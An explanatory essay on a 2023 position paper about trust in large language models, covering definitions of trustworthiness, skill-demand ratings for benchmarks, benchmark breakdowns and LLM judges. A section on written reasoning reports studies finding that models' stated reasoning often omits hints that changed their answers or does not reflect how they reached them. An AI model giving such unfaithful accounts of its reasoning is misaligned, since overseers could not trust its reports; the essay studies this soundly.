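# "Establishing Trustworthiness: Rethinking Tasks and Model Evaluation" (Litschko, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot, Weber-Genzel and Plank, 2023)

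## The paper's argument and its definition of trust

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, for example by translating it, answering questions about it, or judging whether a film review is positive or negative. For most of its history, the field took on such tasks one at a time. Since late 2022, large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and handle many tasks from written instructions, have taken over much of this work. That leaves the problem of how to tell in advance what such a model will do well.

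*Establishing Trustworthiness* is an early attempt at an answer. Robert Litschko and Barbara Plank wrote it with Max Müller-Eberstein, Rob van der Goot and Leon Weber-Genzel at LMU Munich, the IT University of Copenhagen and the Munich Center for Machine Learning. It appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a major NLP conference. It is a position paper with about five pages of argument and no new experiments, so its value depends on how good the argument is.

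### One task from start to finish

Litschko et al. use the term "compartmentalized NLP" for the older practice, in which each language task has its own dataset, model and metric. A diagram on the paper's first page shows the stages, and film reviews are a convenient example to follow through them.

The task begins with an expression, which is the review as some filmgoer wrote it, and an expectation, which is what a human reader would make of it, for instance that the reviewer liked the film. A computer can use neither in that form, so researchers formalize the pair into a dataset. The expression becomes a machine-readable input, perhaps a list of which words occur, and the expectation becomes an output, 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. A model learns from part of the dataset and then predicts the output for each review it has not seen. A metric scores these predictions against the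 actual outputs, for example as the share that match. If the score is high, people trust the model to sort film reviews.

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan did roughly this with three standard learning methods. The methods beat human-produced baselines, but were worse at classifying sentiment than such methods are at classifying topics. Readers of the study knew what the task was, where the examples came from and how the methods compared.

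Nobody knew how to model language understanding as a whole, so researchers deliberately divided it into narrow tasks. Litschko and colleagues borrow this idea of isolated tasks from David Schlangen. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) says a language task has to be restricted enough for current methods to manage but still challenging for the capabilities it involves.

Suppose a parent pastes a review into an LLM and asks whether a nervous ten-year-old would enjoy the film. The parent has just invented a task. The review and the instruction form the expression, but only the parent knows the expectation, and nobody has formalized it. No dataset pairs reviews with verdicts about nervous ten-year-olds. The model learned from web text that its developer may never have described. Its prediction is a paragraph, and there is no agreed metric for scoring it. A high score on classifying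 the sentiment of film reviews is some evidence that the answer will be sensible, but it is hard to say how much. This is what Litschko and colleagues mean when they write that compartmentalization is breaking down at every stage.

### What Hays meant by origin

Litschko et al. take their definition of trustworthiness from David G. Hays, the linguist who coined the term "computational linguistics". Under the label "Working Definition", which is their own, they quote one sentence of his beneath their abstract: "Trust arises from knowledge of origin as well as from knowledge of functional capacity." Hays wrote it in 1979 in *Applications*, near the end of a one-page introduction to six conference papers, as a remark about where trust comes from.

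Hays argues that a computer that converses is an artificial person and must accept the obligations of conversation, including truthfulness. He says people take in knowledge only from sources they trust, which is sensible because they cannot test or correct what they have already internalized. He then asks whether the computer is worthy of trust, a question he had put to students in contexts ranging from arithmetic to friendship. They trusted their pocket calculators to give correct sums but would not accept a computer as a friend. Hays thought that nobody yet had experience of computers that deserved trust in anything but simple matters, and he expected the issue to become serious once computers had important jobs and a crisis came.

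By origin, Hays means a person's genetic and cultural history, which has nothing to do with data. He writes that this history confirms that a neighbour is trustworthy "beyond even broad experience". In his account, people learn only a little about a friend during a friendship, and in a crisis they fall back on inherited mechanisms of trust towards those who "look and smell like us". If Hays is right, computers might never earn this deeper kind of trust, because they share no one's ancestry and better documentation will not change that.

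Litschko and colleagues reinterpret origin as provenance, meaning which data a model learned from and where its abilities come from. This is very useful because developers can record and publish provenance, and outsiders can check it, none of which makes sense for origin as Hays uses the term. The change also drops resemblance, which is a bad guide to trust because it is a large part of how people come to distrust strangers without cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes how stereotypes about groups shape whom people trust.

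Philosophers generally require a trustworthy person to be both competent and willing to do the thing. Hays's origin bears mainly on willingness, since a shared history is a reason to expect a neighbour's help in a fire even if there has never been a fire before. Provenance, in the 2023 version, bears mainly on competence. Knowing that a model learned from a million film reviews is a reason to think it can read film reviews, but it is little help in predicting how the model will behave in a situation unlike any that anyone has tested. So both halves of the 2023 definition are mostly about what a model can do, and willingness is largely left out.

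Hays comes closer to the modern reading in his closing lines, where he writes that the six papers deserve enough trust for readers to learn from them because human beings wrote them and persons of authority selected them. Who wrote the papers and who vetted them is nearly what "provenance" means in the 2023 paper.

### The argument, premise by premise

The authors do not number their premises. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

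1. To trust a model, people need to know both where its abilities come from and what it can do.
2. Compartmentalized NLP supplied both kinds of knowledge, one task at a time.
3. LLMs have removed much of both.
4. So researchers should rebuild tasks and evaluation around trust.

Premise 1 is stronger than the sentence it comes from, because Hays names two sources of trust and the premise makes both necessary. The premise also conflates trust, which is an attitude of the user, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They define trustworthiness as always relative to a contract, an explicit statement of what the model should do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user trusts the model to that contract if the user believes it has this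 capability and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does.

Users may trust a model that isn't trustworthy, for example because its interface is polished, and they may not trust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted, even if the model was good.

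Knowledge does not always produce trust. If the parent learns that the model was trained on almost nothing about children's fears, that knowledge of origin should lower their trust. Learning that the model often misses sarcasm should lower it too. Both kinds of knowledge support warranted trust in good models and warranted distrust in bad ones, so premise 1 can be true only if it is about warranted trust.

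Even then, this may not be true, since people trust many things whose origin they do not know. Hays's students trusted their calculators, though presumably few knew who designed the circuits. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. With LLMs, willingness to use them may even fall as understanding grows. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across seven studies that people who know less about AI are typically keener to use it, apparently because it seems magical to them. The same people rated AI as less capable and less ethical, so being keen to use it is not the same as believing it deserves trust. The finding shows that people will rely on AI without knowledge of it, but does not bear on whether they ought to have some.

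The aspirin case is a bigger problem for the premise, because trust in aspirin was reasonable and rested on a long record of results. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model reasons in an acceptable way, from extrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how it behaves under evaluation, and they hold that either can be warranted. The user also may not need to hold the evidence personally. According to what philosophers call externalism, trust can be justified by the reliability of whatever produced it, even if the person who trusts can't explain it. For example, a patient can reasonably take a competent doctor's word.

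Much of premise 1 survives this objection, though, because extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases have to resemble the cases the user will meet, and success on the test has to require the ability in question. Checking either condition for an LLM soon requires looking at its training data, if only because that data may include the test. On this reading, knowledge of origin matters because it gives people reason to believe the evidence about capacity, not because it is a separate ingredient of trust. This claim is weaker than premise 1 and much easier to defend.

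Litschko et al. imagine a world of full knowledge, in which each request goes to the right model and people can trust the predictions. This raises a small puzzle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there would be no need for trust if success were guaranteed. They seem to want something more like certainty from complete knowledge. People need trust in their actual situation, where they have to act on only some knowledge.

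Premise 2 should also be weakened. Litschko et al. concede in a footnote that the older evaluation protocols were "not without deficiencies", and claim only that they were arguably more varied and better established than today's. The deficiencies were considerable. In *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), Schlangen pointed out that a model sometimes "solves" a dataset without information that the task should require, which makes the dataset a poor example of the task. A sentiment classifier could score well partly by learning which actors appear in films that critics like. Its makers would know the data and the score, but not what the model had learned to do.

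Litschko et al. also write that the field widely adopted and trusted the older method. This describes researchers' attitudes but does not show that their trust was warranted. Compartmentalized NLP supplied a defined task, known data and an agreed measure of performance, which made mistakes easier to find but gave much less insight into why a model succeeded.

Premise 3 is the best supported of the three, although its evidence is a short history with citations rather than a measurement. In that history, models become harder to interpret well before ChatGPT. Researchers once chose by hand the features a model could use. Neural networks then learned their own representations, first of whole words and later of word fragments shared across languages, which are harder to interpret. Single models that go straight from input to answer replaced systems built as a chain of inspectable steps. LLMs continued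 these trends. With LLMs, users also write the tasks, and the provenance of the training data is typically unknown. Developers can publish their data, so the unknown provenance is partly a choice, and premise 3 is therefore not a law about large models.

If the premises hold in their trimmed form, people often lack good grounds for trusting LLMs. The claim that new tasks and evaluations would supply those grounds for requests that nobody has thought of yet needs further argument. A more modest response is to limit what an LLM is used for and test it on that use. For example, a hospital that uses an LLM only to sort incoming letters by urgency can write down that job, collect examples and measure the results. This would restore the compartments, but they would apply to the use instead of the model.

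### Trustworthy to do what?

That response fits a rival definition from Vashistha and Farahi's *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024). They start with a formula common in philosophy, "A trusts B to do X". Because they want to define a property of the model rather than an attitude of the user, they drop A and ask when B is trustworthy to do X.

They answer for one class of X, yes-or-no decisions. The model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A utility function U says how good or bad each result is; a missed tumour might cost far more than a false alarm. Write M(f, U) for the highest expected utility that anyone can get out of model f by choosing the threshold well. Then a model g is trustworthy for a class of utility functions if

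M(g, U) ≥ M(f, U) for every U in the class and every rival model f.

The definition has three conditions. Reliance means that a best decision rule exists, competence means that the inequality holds, and confidence means that a statistical test on real cases supports the inequality.

Vashistha and Farahi prove that for these decisions a model need only rank cases in the correct order, even if its probabilities are wrong. Many researchers, by contrast, treat calibration as a requirement of trustworthiness, meaning that 70 per cent of the cases a model rates at 70 per cent should turn out positive. Vashistha and Farahi ran simulations with 400 datasets of 15,000 cases each. A miscalibrated model with the right ranking did about as well as the ideal classifier, while a calibrated model that they had built to mislead did consistently worse.

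The definition does not mention a model's origin, so a model of wholly unknown provenance could qualify as trustworthy, which seems right for sorting film reviews. But the definition does not cover the parent's question, which has no yes-or-no score and no agreed utility function. It is also comparative, so the best possible model passes even if it is often wrong because little information is available. Finally, the confidence condition needs test cases that represent future cases, which for an LLM raises the question of provenance again.

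More recent work leans towards trust "to do X". *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats trustworthiness as dependent on context and collects a system's contracts into a "trustworthiness profile". The practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), from fields such as insurance and subsea vehicles, agree that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. But there is no consensus. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found conceptions ranging from justified reliance on a system's robustness to regulation and accountability for harm.

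Hays's sentence is a poor alternative to these definitions because it doesn't define a trustworthy system. It works better as an account of the evidence that a system is trustworthy. "To do X" specifies what has to be true of the model, and people use knowledge of its origin and capacity to find out whether it is true.

### The four desiderata and their limits

Litschko and colleagues break that evidence into four requirements, which they call desiderata. Their conference poster puts them more plainly than the paper does.

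- D1, knowledge of model input, is knowing which ingredients went into an output, from the user's instructions to facts stored inside the model.
- D2, knowledge of model behaviour, is knowing which skills the model used to turn those ingredients into an answer.
- D3, knowledge of evaluation protocols, is knowing what a test result reveals about the model's abilities, including on tasks outside the test.
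- D4, knowledge of data origin, is knowing what the model learned from and whether that included the test itself.

Litschko et al. classify D1, D2 and D3 under functional capacity and only D4 under origin. The division is not clean, because in discussing D1 they also complain that we have lost knowledge of where the contents of a model's representations come from.

Knowledge facets help meet these requirements. Litschko et al. define a facet as any factor that improves knowledge of functional capacity or of origin. A facet is local if it concerns a single question or input, and global if it concerns a dataset or task. It is descriptive if someone can simply record it, and inferred if someone has to work it out. For a model that judges reviews, the website a review came from is local and descriptive, while the model's reliance on an actor's name in judging that review is local and inferred.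 The language of a whole collection of reviews is global and descriptive, while the model's general weakness on sarcastic reviews is global and inferred. The scheme is useful for sorting research, but because anything that improves this knowledge counts as a facet, it doesn't show which facets matter most or how many would be enough.

Litschko et al. acknowledge that their proposals depend heavily on human judgement and expert annotation, which take time and money and may slow research, though they think this is almost always worthwhile. To keep the paper short, they also leave out social and demographic bias, discrimination against minorities and hate speech. They say these topics would belong under D4 because they concern where a model's biases originate.

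That last placement is too narrow. Someone could trace a model's prejudice to its exact source in the training data and measure it precisely. They would then have both kinds of knowledge, but the model would still be prejudiced. Jacovi and colleagues handle this case more naturally by treating non-discrimination as a separate contract, which a model may or may not be able to keep.

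## Which skills a task requires and which a model uses

When a parent asks an LLM whether a nervous ten-year-old would enjoy a film, two of the four desiderata bear on the answer. With knowledge of model input (D1), the parent would know what the model drew on, and with knowledge of model behaviour (D2), how it used that to reach a verdict. Litschko and colleagues describe how NLP lost insight into both as its models became more powerful.

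Under D1, the loss came in stages. When learned features first replaced hand-picked ones, each word had its own list of numbers, and researchers could still check these word by word. In an analogy test, they would take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man", add those for "woman", and see whether the result was close to "queen". Word fragments that several languages share need more complicated tests. The fragment "die" is a verb in English and an article in German, so its numbers reflect both uses, which makes it much harder to tell where any of them came from.

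A review containing the sentence "I can't say I was bored" illustrates the loss under D2. In an older pipeline, one component labelled the parts of speech, another worked out the grammar, and a third judged the sentiment. If the system called the review unfavourable, an engineer could read each stage's output and might find that the grammar component had lost the "can't". An end-to-end model returns only "unfavourable". Pipelines were not necessarily more accurate, since they passed mistakes from one stage to the next, but people could find those mistakes.

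### Does a model have to be right every time?

In discussing D2, Litschko and colleagues write that because nobody can build models whose answers are always correct and current, "we cannot trust to employ these models at a large scale" in settings that depend on reliability and transparency. This is a surprisingly strong claim, since no human expert meets that standard. Doctors misdiagnose patients and textbooks go out of date, yet hospitals and schools rely on both at a large scale.

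A better argument about scale is that ten thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake about the same drug on the same day, whereas ten thousand doctors make different mistakes, which colleagues often catch. Good doctors also tend to know when to refer a patient to someone else. These are reasons to want to know where a model's errors fall, but not to demand that it make none. A model that is wrong in 5% of cases but flags most of them may well deserve more trust than one that is wrong in 1% without warning. The paper comes close to this standard a sentence later, where its open questions include how to make models better at detecting the limits of their knowledge.

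### What an instance requires and what the model does

The paper's first proposal is to treat an LLM as a solver of single instances and to separate the skills an instance requires from the skills the model uses. Classifying the sentiment of the review "I can't say I was bored" requires handling negation. But a model could also get it right because the review comes from a website where nearly everyone is enthusiastic. It would then fail on the same sentence from a website with harsher reviews.

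Litschko and colleagues sort earlier research on skills into two groups. Linguistic approaches start from human abilities. One is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on the numbers a model computes internally to see whether it can recover, say, the tense of a verb. Another is the checklist, a set of small tests that each target one ability, such as adding "not" to a sentence to see whether the model's prediction flips. A third, linguistic profiling, relates many measurable features of a text, such as sentence length, to what a model represents or gets wrong. In model-driven approaches, researchers start from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and look for the regions responsible for a skill.

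None of these methods fully establishes what an instance requires. A probe can find information about tense that the model never uses, and a region of parameters shows only how one model performs the task. The paper also uses the term "local facet" inconsistently, defining it as a fact about an instance but applying it to these regions, which belong to a model.

"Establishing Trustworthiness" also finds the methods for identifying which skills a model used inadequate. Attribution methods trace a prediction back to influential training examples, or imitate the model with a simpler one that people can read, such as a decision tree. This work usually relies on data for one task, so it misses what the model memorized in its general training. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps or call a tool such as a calculator produces a visible record, but that record leaves out knowledge the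 model applies internally. For example, a log may show that the model multiplied 14 by 31 without showing why it chose those numbers. The underlying worry is that neural networks take shortcuts and often make the right prediction for the wrong reason.

"Establishing Trustworthiness" calls for an LLM that can attribute its output to its internal knowledge and to the skills it used to combine that knowledge. Failing that, it would accept a transparent companion model that explains the LLM's inferences at least approximately. However, a model's account of itself is more output that someone has to check. A companion model can agree with the LLM on every test case and still reach its answers differently, so their agreement doesn't establish which skills the LLM used.

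### Sending each request to the right model

In the paper's thought experiment, full knowledge lets each request go to the right model, but routing requests this way requires much less. A dispatcher would estimate each available model's chance of handling a request, send the request to the model with the best chance, and reject it if even that chance was low. If the estimates are accurate, the dispatcher doesn't need to know which skills the models use or what data they were trained on.

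*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) describes a system that provides much of what such a dispatcher would need. The system, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), rates how much of each ability a question demands, using 18 rubrics that each run from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, so roughly one in a thousand can solve a question at level 4.

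The LLM GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Litschko and colleagues had thought that expert annotators should ideally do this sort of work. In a check on 900 ratings, GPT-4o agreed well with the consensus of human raters, who were five of the paper's authors. Some of these raters could not explain their own scores afterwards, possibly because they were tired.

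The team then ran 15 LLMs on all the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale. Roughly, they fitted a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness of the curve. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. For each level of a demand, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added copies of the hardest questions to the test, that percentage would fall below 40, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

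Zhou and colleagues give a small example of how to use such numbers. Suppose a model has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and meets a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting demands from abilities gives (1, −2, 3, 2). They predict failure because the second ability falls two levels short, and the surplus of 3 on the third ability does not help. They also predict that the model would have about an even chance if its second ability were at 4, and would probably succeed if the second demand were much lower. They call this causal explanation, which is a bit too strong a term, because the subtraction only gives a hypothesis about the cause. Testing it would mean changing that one demand and observing the result.

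### How good the predictions are

The team produced the reported forecasts with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, rather than by subtraction. They trained one forest for each LLM to turn a question's ratings into a probability of success. The ratings also include how hard the answer is to guess. The team scored the forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random question the model got right had a higher forecast than a random question it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

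The preprint and the *Nature* version both report an average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate LLMs, of 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a benchmark's average accuracy as the prediction gives an AUROC of 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer and so cannot rank them.

Average accuracy is a weak baseline, though. On familiar tasks, an LLM that the team had trained on the text of the questions did just as well as the rubrics. The rubrics did slightly better on new tasks (0.81 versus 0.79) and had a clearer lead on new benchmarks. Once the ratings existed, training on them also took seconds rather than hundreds of hours. The drop on new benchmarks is more worrying because it mainly affected reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues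 attribute this to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, which is plausible but untested.

Even an AUROC of 0.75 is progress, since the supplement to the *Nature* version cites an earlier finding that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. But the figures do not show that routing works, because AUROC measures how well a forecast ranks questions for one model, whereas a router has to rank models on one question. If the same questions were hard for every model, the forecasts could be excellent and still not help choose between models. Zhou and colleagues claim only that it is "conceivable" that routers using their ratings would do similarly well on new tasks.

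The test also leaves out requests like the parent's. The ADeLe Team excluded tasks with several valid answers or no objective truth, and dropped questions on which two LLM graders disagreed. All the questions are text, and none is rated above level 5, the top category, so estimates of ability beyond that level are extrapolations. The team acknowledges in its explainer that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint, so the scales now need harder questions at the top.

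### Benchmarks that measure something else

ADeLe's ratings also show how much of each ability existing benchmarks require. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a good benchmark. It should be sensitive, meaning its demands on the ability it is meant to measure average at least 2 and vary widely (a standard deviation of at least 1). It should also be specific, meaning its demands on every other ability average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

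MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but it met the sensitivity condition only for the ability to find relevant details in a text. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team lists the abilities it is supposed to measure and the abilities it does measure, then calculates what share of all the listed abilities appear on both lists. The share was highest for SciBench, a set of science problems, at 40 per cent, and was zero for nine of the 14.

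A zero is less serious than it sounds, because a benchmark can test only what it claims to and still fail the sensitivity condition. A set of uniformly easy logic puzzles would fail because it could not distinguish a good reasoner from a brilliant one. The team also chose the thresholds and decided how to translate each benchmark's claims into ADeLe's categories. Still, the results are a good reason not to read a score on a "reasoning" benchmark as a measure of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K and 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, both of which are called reasoning benchmarks. OlymMATH Hard's much higher demand ratings easily account for the gap.

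### The right answer by another route

Suppose someone gives a model the coordinates of two towns and asks for the distance between them. A rubric would rate this task as requiring quantitative and perhaps spatial reasoning, but the model may have read the distance somewhere and remembered it. ADeLe would count the correct answer as evidence of quantitative ability, and it might correctly predict the model's performance on the next pair of well-known towns without showing which skill the model used.

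Psychometricians call two abilities compensatory if one can make up for a lack of the other. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognizing a person by face or by voice. ADeLe's rating for how unusual a question is should help identify some cases of recall, but it can't show whether a model calculated or recalled the answer to a given question. Compensatory abilities also complicate the 2023 proposal, because an instance that can be solved by either calculation or memory has no single list of required skills, only several lists that would each be enough.

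Someone who just wants the distance between London and Paris has little reason to care whether a model calculates it from coordinates or recalls it. The difference matters a lot if the towns are fictional, or if the question asks about a road that opened last week. A direct way to find out which the model does is to change the coordinates and see whether the answer changes to match.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

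Reading the model's working would be simpler. Mondorf and Plank (2024) did this in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. They gave five open models 12 logic problems about coloured marbles, five times each, and had two annotators check all 300 responses. Zephyr-7B gave the correct answer 45 per cent of the time but reasoned soundly only 25 per cent of the time. The figures were 55 and 25 per cent for Mistral-7B, and 46.7 and zero per cent for LLaMA-2-7B.

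They conclude that models are often "right but for the wrong reasons". Since each problem had a true-or-false answer, random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so many of the models' correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Plank nevertheless made the finding part of her case about trust. In a keynote that year, *Bridging NLP & Survey Research* (2024), she put it on a slide with the warning "CoT is Not Sound!", referring to chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

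One response that they print shows how such reasoning goes wrong. The premises are that a box contains a pink marble if and only if it contains an olive one, that if it contains an olive marble it also contains a brown one, and that it contains either a brown or a black marble but not both. The task is to decide whether it follows that the box contains either a pink or a black marble but not both. LLaMA-2-70B's response assumed a pink marble, derived that there was no black one, and answered "true". It left out the case with no pink marble, where the box could contain only a brown one, so the conclusion does not follow. If the second premise had also been an "if and only if", the same incomplete argument would have led to the correct answer.

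Today's leading models are far better at logic, so these percentages are out of date. They also measure only the soundness of the written argument, not its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model could recall a memorized distance between two towns and then write out a flawless calculation that it didn't use to get the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint towards some answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than other models, since *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that found them substantially more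 so, although it tested only one kind of hint.

Some of this unfaithfulness may be hard to avoid. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a model computes along many paths at once but writes one word at a time, so a written rationale can capture at most one of the paths that led to the answer. This explains omissions better than misleading statements. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that at other times models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the difference to task difficulty, and tests it by planting errors in the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows.

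A model that has to calculate the distance between the two towns probably needs its written steps, so they are decent evidence of what it did. The steps are less reliable when the model has memorized the distance, because it can then answer without them, and this is the case that someone checking for recall wants to detect.

Looking inside the model may eventually help show which skills it uses. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how a model's internal states and its visible text develop during an answer, and finds that the two develop more similarly when the reasoning is faithful. It measures the text by how often each word occurs, which is a crude guide to an argument's content.

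*Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester changes the factors that the model's stated reasoning cites as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. For example, if the reasoning cites the coordinates, new coordinates should give a new distance. This would make the self-attribution that Litschko and colleagues want at least partly checkable. A pass would show that the coordinates mattered, but the model might also have relied on something missing from its stated reasoning.

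## What a benchmark score leaves out

Most people choose a model with high scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions, and few check its reasoning one question at a time. D3, knowledge of evaluation protocols, concerns how much users can learn from those scores about their own task.

Litschko and colleagues accept that a benchmark gives people grounds to trust a model with the tasks it covers. But users bring other tasks, and it is unclear how well the model will do on those. By 2023, some developers were addressing this by collecting a wide variety of user requests, asking people or a larger LLM which answers were better, and averaging the results. This covers more uses, but Litschko et al. object that it is costly and had no accepted protocol. Averaging also hides poor performance on rare requests. If one request in ten thousand resembles the parent's question about a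 nervous ten-year-old, a model could answer all such questions badly and its average would barely change.

### Breaking the score into parts

"Establishing Trustworthiness" criticizes the expectation that a newly published model should beat previous ones on some benchmark. If a model's total score is lower, nobody may notice that it handles part of the problem better. The paper's second proposal is therefore to report results for each sub-problem as well as the total.

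Suppose two models classify 100 film reviews, 20 of which depend on a negation, such as "I can't say I was bored".

| | Plain reviews correct (of 80) | Negated reviews correct (of 20) | Total correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Model B | 66 | 16 | 82 |

Model A wins on the total, but model B gets twice as many negated reviews right. If s is the share of negated reviews that a user will meet, the expected accuracies are:

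Model A: 0.95(1 − s) + 0.40s

Model B: 0.825(1 − s) + 0.80s

Model B does better when s is above about 0.24. So a website whose reviewers use understatement only slightly more often than those in the benchmark should choose Model B, despite its lower score. The two-point gap in the totals could also easily be due to chance, but the gap on negation is less likely to be.

Litschko et al. conclude that we can't trust reported record scores while these details remain hidden. That is a bit strong, since the total is a good guide for anyone whose reviews resemble the benchmark's. A breakdown is also easy to overinterpret, because twenty examples are not many and someone who compares models on dozens of sub-problems will find some large gaps by chance.

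A breakdown shows how often model B fails on negation, but someone has to read the answers to find out what goes wrong. NLP researchers often do this for a few examples they pick themselves, which makes their findings hard to compare. Litschko and colleagues propose that each benchmark come with a standard protocol for qualitative analysis, so that later researchers can combine findings from many papers.

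Litschko et al. suggest adding diagnostic examples to existing datasets, as in GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks. GLUE's creators chose its diagnostic examples by hand and annotated each with the linguistic phenomena it involves. Ideally, the added examples would cover every ability a task requires, and experts would select them because the required skills probably differ from task to task. ADeLe's demand ratings now provide something similar, with an LLM in place of the experts. Either way, the categories limit what anyone can find. For example, people won't write diagnostic examples of understatement until they suspect it is a problem.

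### Is it worth the cost?

All this takes expert time. Litschko and colleagues reply that slower analysis is almost always worthwhile. That may be true, but they ignore what else the experts could be doing with that time. And if a careful analysis takes six months, users may have moved on to another model before the analysis appears.

A better reply is that much of the work doesn't have to be repeated. Once experts have written the diagnostic examples, researchers can test every later model on them, at least until the examples leak into training data or become too easy. Reading the answers takes the most work, because someone has to do it again for each model. Whether the proposal is practical therefore depends a lot on whether LLMs can do some of the reading, which is one of the questions Barbara Plank took up next.

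### Evidence filed under the desiderata

In an October 2024 talk to survey researchers at the University of Maryland, Plank used the four desiderata as headings for recent findings. For example, she included evidence under model behaviour (D2) that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's performance, and that good prompts transfer poorly to other datasets and models. This evidence fits D3 equally well, because it means a benchmark score depends partly on the wording the tester happened to choose.

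The main examples under D3 concern how testers extract and judge answers. An LLM produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a multiple-choice test, a tester can skip the written answer, compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first token, and record the most likely one as the model's choice. But a chat model's written answer may begin with "Sure", or the model may refuse to answer.

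Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *My Answer is C*, using six open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options shuffled, and trained a classifier to identify the option given in each written answer. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first token did not match the written answer in up to 66.2 per cent of cases. Refusals explained some of these mismatches, but far from all. For the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method recorded "C" about 85 per cent of the time when the prompt included "C" as a sample answer.

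They also tried MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0 per cent on its written answers and 34.9 per cent by first token, so the quicker method underestimated its performance. The two methods disagreed on 51.4 per cent of the questions, even though the scores differed by only six points. Many of the disagreements must have cancelled out or been between two wrong answers, so two tests can produce similar totals while recording quite different behaviour.

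A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also change less than first-token answers when testers alter the questions. All of these models are long out of date, and first-token scoring makes little sense for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

### Can an LLM do the judging?

Written answers need a reader, and testers increasingly use another LLM. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested this practice with 11 models on 20 datasets that already had human judgements, more than 70,000 items in all. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions that the human judges had received. For judgements in categories, they measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

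κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of items and would be expected to agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.6.

GPT-4o, one of the two best models on this measure, had an average κ of only 0.28, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.84 on one test of whether responses followed instructions and −0.24, worse than chance, on one dataset about conversation safety. On a dataset of logical reasoning strategies, it reached 0.42, while human judges agreed perfectly. Identifying such strategies is close to the reading that a qualitative protocol would require. For graded judgements, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed more with people about human writing than about machine-generated text, even though testers mostly want LLM judges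 for the latter.

Plank told her audience that LLMs were not ready to replace human judges. Bavaresco and colleagues, however, found LLMs reliable on some tasks, and they advise checking an LLM against human judgements for each task before using it as a judge.

Newer models have changed the results more than the advice. In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test for when an LLM can replace a human annotator, but it works only if the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that restriction. They take three human labels for each item, swap one for the LLM's label, and see whether agreement falls. If R_h is the agreement among the humans and R_m is the agreement after the swap, the LLM passes when repeated resampling makes it sufficiently certain that:

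R_m > R_h − 0.1(1 − R_h)

So if the humans agree at 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

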